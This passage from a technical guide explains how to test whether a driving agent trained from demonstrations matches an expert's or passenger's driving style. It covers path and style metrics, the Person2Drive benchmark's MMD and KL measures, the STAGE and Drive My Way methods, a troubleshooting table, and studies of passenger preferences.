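2. Path error: let the agent drive, and measure its distance from the expert's line at the same points on the track.
3. Style indicators: compare quantities such as peak braking, following distance and steering speed over many drives.
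4. Safety: count collisions, trips off the road and unfinished drives.
5. Judgement: have the expert compare drives without knowing who or what drove them.

The first two correspond to Toyota's open-loop and closed-loop similarity, and the Lexus agents showed that neither can replace the other. Both need a baseline, which the expert's own laps can provide. If the expert's held-out laps are typically 0.3 metres from the average of the training laps, an agent that is 0.35 metres from that average has little room to improve on this measure.

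Measuring only the path can miss differences that passengers notice. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, had 24 people ride in a simulator with three automated drivers. Two replayed recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third was a neural network trained on ten people's driving. All three kept to similar positions in the lane. The network sped up and slowed down in much the same places as the defensive driver, but less smoothly, and passengers rated its driving less comfortable and less natural than the defensive driver's.

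Testing safety requires many drives. If the agent doesn't crash in 50 independent drives, its true crash rate could still be almost 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range).

When an expert judges the agent's driving, it takes some care to hide who drove. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), people rated replays of their own driving among other styles. Some pilot participants recognised themselves from quirks of the simulator's brakes and steering. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the other cars, reordered the tasks and smoothed the recorded paths. The expert should also say separately which drive looks like their own and which they would want from the agent. The judges in Löckel and colleagues' study decided only whether a lap looked human.

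Every measurement should include an agent trained on the reward alone and one trained by imitation alone. If the combined agent is no closer to the expert than the reward-only agent, the demonstrations have not improved its style. If it is no safer or better at recovering than the imitation-only agent, practising with the reward has added little. A useful summary is the share of the possible improvement that the demonstrations achieve:

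$$f=\frac{S_{\text{combined}}-S_{\text{reward}}}{S_{\text{expert}}-S_{\text{reward}}},$$

where $S$ is any similarity score and $S_{\text{expert}}$ compares the expert's drives with other drives by the same expert.

Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds. With three runs per method, there is a 1 in 20 chance that every combined agent will beat every reward-only agent even if the methods are equally good. With five runs per method, that chance falls to 1 in 252.

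The engineer should repeat the tests during training and plot similarity to the expert against return. The plot is most informative after the agent's return passes the expert's. If similarity falls steadily from there, the method is raising the agent's return by moving it away from the expert's preferences.

### Fifty drivers on the same roads

*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Person2Drive, a benchmark that tests whether a model drives like a particular person. Fifty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive four routes of about a kilometre each in the CARLA simulator. Each person drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice, for a total of about 1,000 drives and 55 hours of data.

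The repeats show how much each driver's braking varies, which makes it possible to separate style from chance. Suppose that on a single drive each over the same route, one person's hardest braking is 3.0 m/s² and another's is 3.5. If each person's hardest braking varies between drives with a standard deviation of 0.5, this difference could easily arise by chance. If the averages still differ by 0.5 after eight drives each, the gap is twice its standard error and much more likely to reflect style.

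Dong and colleagues summarise driving with a *style vector* of ten numbers, drawn from indicators such as acceleration, lane changes and time to collision. They rescale each number separately for every route, because 80 km/h may be aggressive in a city and cautious on a motorway. They chose the ten indicators that varied most between drivers. This helps to tell drivers apart, but it could exclude a habit that all the drivers share and the agent lacks. For example, if nobody in the study jerks the wheel, steering smoothness might be left out, and an agent that jerks it would go unnoticed. An engineer testing an agent should include the indicators on which it differs from the expert.

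To compare two sets of style vectors, Dong and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It starts from a similarity function $k$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{XX}+\overline{k}_{YY}-2\,\overline{k}_{XY},$$

where the first two terms are the average similarity within each set and $\overline{k}_{XY}$ is the average similarity between the sets. If drives are 0.9 similar within each set and 0.8 similar across them, $\text{MMD}^2$ is $0.9+0.9-1.6=0.2$, and MMD is about 0.45. Dong and colleagues convert this to a similarity score, $1/(1+\text{MMD})$, which here is 0.69.

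Since $k$ lies between 0 and 1, MMD cannot exceed $\sqrt 2$, and the score can't fall below 0.41 however different the drivers are. Small samples lower the score, because the averages within each set include every vector's similarity to itself, which is 1. If separate drives by one person are 0.8 similar on average, comparing four of them with four others gives an average $\text{MMD}^2$ of 0.1 and a score of about 0.76, even though the style is the same. Comparisons should therefore use equal numbers of drives.

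The benchmark also uses KL divergence. For each indicator, this means sorting the values into bins and comparing how often each driver's values fall into each bin. If $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the two drivers' shares in bin $b$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_b p_b\log\frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

KL divergence changes when the two drivers are swapped, so Dong and colleagues use a symmetric version. They also add a constant, $10^{-8}$, to avoid dividing by zero in empty bins. If one driver has 2% of their values in a bin that the other never reaches, that bin alone still adds about 0.29. KL divergence is therefore good at revealing behaviour that the expert never shows, but one unusual drive can dominate it.

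| Comparison of recorded drives | MMD similarity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Same driver | 0.941 | 0.023 |
| Different drivers | 0.681 | 0.470 |

Both measures clearly distinguish the drivers, but making a model drive like one of them was much harder. Dong and colleagues started with a general driving model and trained a small network to predict the style vector from a planned path. They then adjusted only the last part of the general model, so that its planned paths had style vectors closer to the chosen driver's.

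Adapting the model to each driver raised its average similarity to that driver from 0.6652 to 0.6800. The gain was statistically significant, and 84% of drivers benefited on one route and 76% on the other. But the share $f$ is only about 5% when it is calculated with the unadapted model instead of the reward-only agent. The adapted models were about as similar to their own drivers as two different people are to each other.

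In a separate study, 50 participants compared the models, and 76% preferred the adapted one on the first route and 72% on the second. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that their score matches human perception of style. However, the adapted model also drove better overall. Its driving score rose from 58 to 70, though its success rate fell slightly, from 98.9% to 98.4%. Participants may have preferred it for its better driving, so a preference test needs a comparison agent that drives equally well in another style.

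### Style values and instructions

Recordings of a person's driving show only how they drove on those days, not how they want the car to drive when they are late for a train or have a sleeping child in the car. They can specify this with a style value or a spoken instruction, and can request gentler driving than any they recorded.

*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the user a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). The model learns this scale from pairs of recorded actions, using the same kind of formula as the reward learned from comparisons in Gran Turismo. The more aggressive action in each pair is the one that scores more points under a fixed rule. Actions get points for speed and throttle and, when another car is within 20 metres, for being close to it and leaving the lane line.

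To test the slider, Liu and colleagues calculated style values for a human drive, fed them to the model, and checked whether the style values of the resulting drive rose and fell with the human's. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sequences have the same order, and report that STAGE scored closer to 1 than a model with three fixed styles. This shows that the slider works as designed, but it is weaker evidence of agreement with users, because the model learned its style scale from the rule and not from users' ratings.

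In a separate test on 20 random simulated roads, STAGE safely completed 92.1% of the distance on average, compared with 78.6% for the model with three fixed styles and 51.0% for behaviour cloning.

A single number is also an imprecise way to describe driving style. Liu and colleagues found that the same setting could mean both full acceleration from a standstill and a slow turn at a junction, so users might have to keep moving the slider. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) warns that words are imprecise too, since two people who both prefer "aggressive" driving may disagree about following distance, acceleration and overtaking. Person2Drive's results support this warning. Its models trained on aggressive, normal or conservative groups had similarity scores of only about 0.62 with individual drivers, lower than the unadapted model.

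*Drive My Way* combines a personal profile with instructions. Thirty people completed a questionnaire about their background and driving, then drove 20 scenarios in CARLA. Wang and colleagues trained the model to connect each profile with that person's driving, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for driving like them. They used 25 drivers for this stage and set aside the other five.

They tested similarity in two ways. For the *alignment score*, they grouped the drivers by their recordings and counted how often a drive generated for a driver fell into that driver's group. Ten evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the generated drives resembled the driver's recordings. The table compares the results with those of an earlier method that adjusts only the balance between speed and comfort.

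| Driver | Alignment, earlier method | Alignment, *Drive My Way* | Rating, earlier method | Rating, *Drive My Way* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, used in training | 0.42 | 0.92 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| 2, used in training | 0.58 | 0.92 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| 3, new | 0.25 | 0.83 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 4, new | 0.33 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 8.0 |

These are good results, especially for the new drivers. But each alignment score covers only 12 test routes, so 0.92 means 11 correct out of 12. Matching the right group is also easier than matching one person. The ratings measure whether other people see a resemblance, which may not be what the driver cares about.

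Another five evaluators judged how well drives matched their instructions. In emergency braking, *Drive My Way* averaged 8.4 out of 10 for conservative instructions, compared with 6.9 for the model it was built on. But two evaluators gave every model higher marks for its conservative drives than for its aggressive ones in all four types of scenario, and the other three did the opposite. The rating also covered comfort and perceived safety, so the evaluators' own tastes probably affected it. Separate questions about style and quality would have made the results easier to interpret.

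### Finding the cause of a failed test

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| High return, but the wrong manner | The reward omits something, and imitation is too weak or a Q-filter removes it | Add the missing term if the expert can name it; otherwise remove the filter and raise the imitation weight, or add a style reward |
| Correct actions on recordings, but drift when driving | The recordings contain too few recoveries, or the reward favours another line | Record recoveries, or reward closeness to the expert's path |
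| Style that fades late in training | The imitation weight decays, or the critic's estimates grow and outweigh it | Stop the decay, or adjust the weight to hold the agent to a similarity limit |
| Copied mistakes | The demonstrations include errors or habits that the expert doesn't want to keep | Ask the expert to mark them, and turn off imitation there |
| Unstable critic values | The critic overrates unrecorded actions, or the data mix time steps or mislabel endings | Check the data first; then use layer normalisation, two critics or a smaller share of expert data |
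| Good scores, but the expert still objects | The indicators miss something, or the expert wants something they didn't demonstrate | Ask about specific moments, and let the expert choose between agents |

The comparison agents help to identify the likely cause of a failure. If the combined agent lets the car drift off line, the engineer can start the imitation-only agent from the same slightly displaced positions. If that agent drifts too, the recordings probably lack examples of recovery. If it returns to the line, the reward is the more likely cause.

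If the agent gradually loses the expert's style during training, logging the sizes of the critic's gradient and the imitation gradient separately can help diagnose the cause, since a fixed imitation weight loses influence as the critic's gradient grows. Saving the agent at regular intervals also lets the expert compare earlier and later versions and identify when the style disappeared.

An engineer can detect an unstable critic by comparing its value estimates with the highest possible return. If the car can earn at most 7 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, no true value can exceed $7/(1-0.99)=700$. An estimate of 900 must therefore be wrong, even if the training curve looks smooth. Estimates below the limit can still be wrong, so the engineer should also compare them with the discounted returns the agent later earns.

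### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Matching the recordings is the right aim only if the expert wants what they demonstrated. Basu and colleagues tested this with 15 people, who first drove in a simulator and later rode as passengers. The participants compared their own driving style with a defensive one, an aggressive one and another participant's, without knowing which was which. On average, they preferred a more defensive style than their own.

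Depending on the task, 80–93% of participants chose the driving style they thought was most like theirs, but 46–67% failed to identify their own. If such a passenger asks for a car that "drives like me", an accurate copy of their driving may disappoint them.

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with 32 people on a simulated country road. Participants rated a passive style 8.40 out of 10 for comfort, staying in the lane centre 7.92, a replay of their own driving 7.06, and a sporty style 5.80. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay. Half had never used a driving simulator before, so the replays may have included clumsy driving, and part of their low rating may reflect skill rather than style.

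People may want an automated car to drive only slightly differently from how they drive themselves. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) asked 103 people how fast they would drive in various written scenarios, and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On average they wanted the car to be about 3 km/h slower. The gap was smaller for people who trusted automated cars more, falling on the fitted line from almost 8 km/h at the lowest level of trust to near zero at the highest. The journeys were imagined, and trust explained only about 15% of the variation, but the result suggests that a passenger's preferences may change as they get used to the car.

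A person can also find one driving style more comfortable than another when both seem about equally close to their own. Peng and colleagues defined "natural" driving as the kind closest to the participant's own. Participants who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive driver about as natural as the defensive one, but found the defensive one more comfortable.

Evidence on whether people prefer their own driving style is mixed. Haselberger and colleagues cite several studies in which people did, and others in which the preference depended on age. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing* reports that drivers preferred an automated system whose lane changes were quite unlike their own, but it suggests that they liked not having to intervene, so their preference is weak evidence about the lane changes themselves.

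How closely the agent should match the expert's driving depends on what the agent is for. An agent that stands in for a professional test driver should drive as the professional does, even if the professional would rather be a passenger in a gentler car. Ju and colleagues' comparison with a driver's feedback on car setups is a suitable test for such an agent. For an agent that drives a passenger, recordings of the passenger's own driving are better used as a starting point. An engineer could train several agents, some gentler than the recordings, let the passenger ride with each without knowing which is which, and use the one the passenger chooses as the new target. Offering the choice again after a few months would be worthwhile, since the passenger may trust the car more by then.
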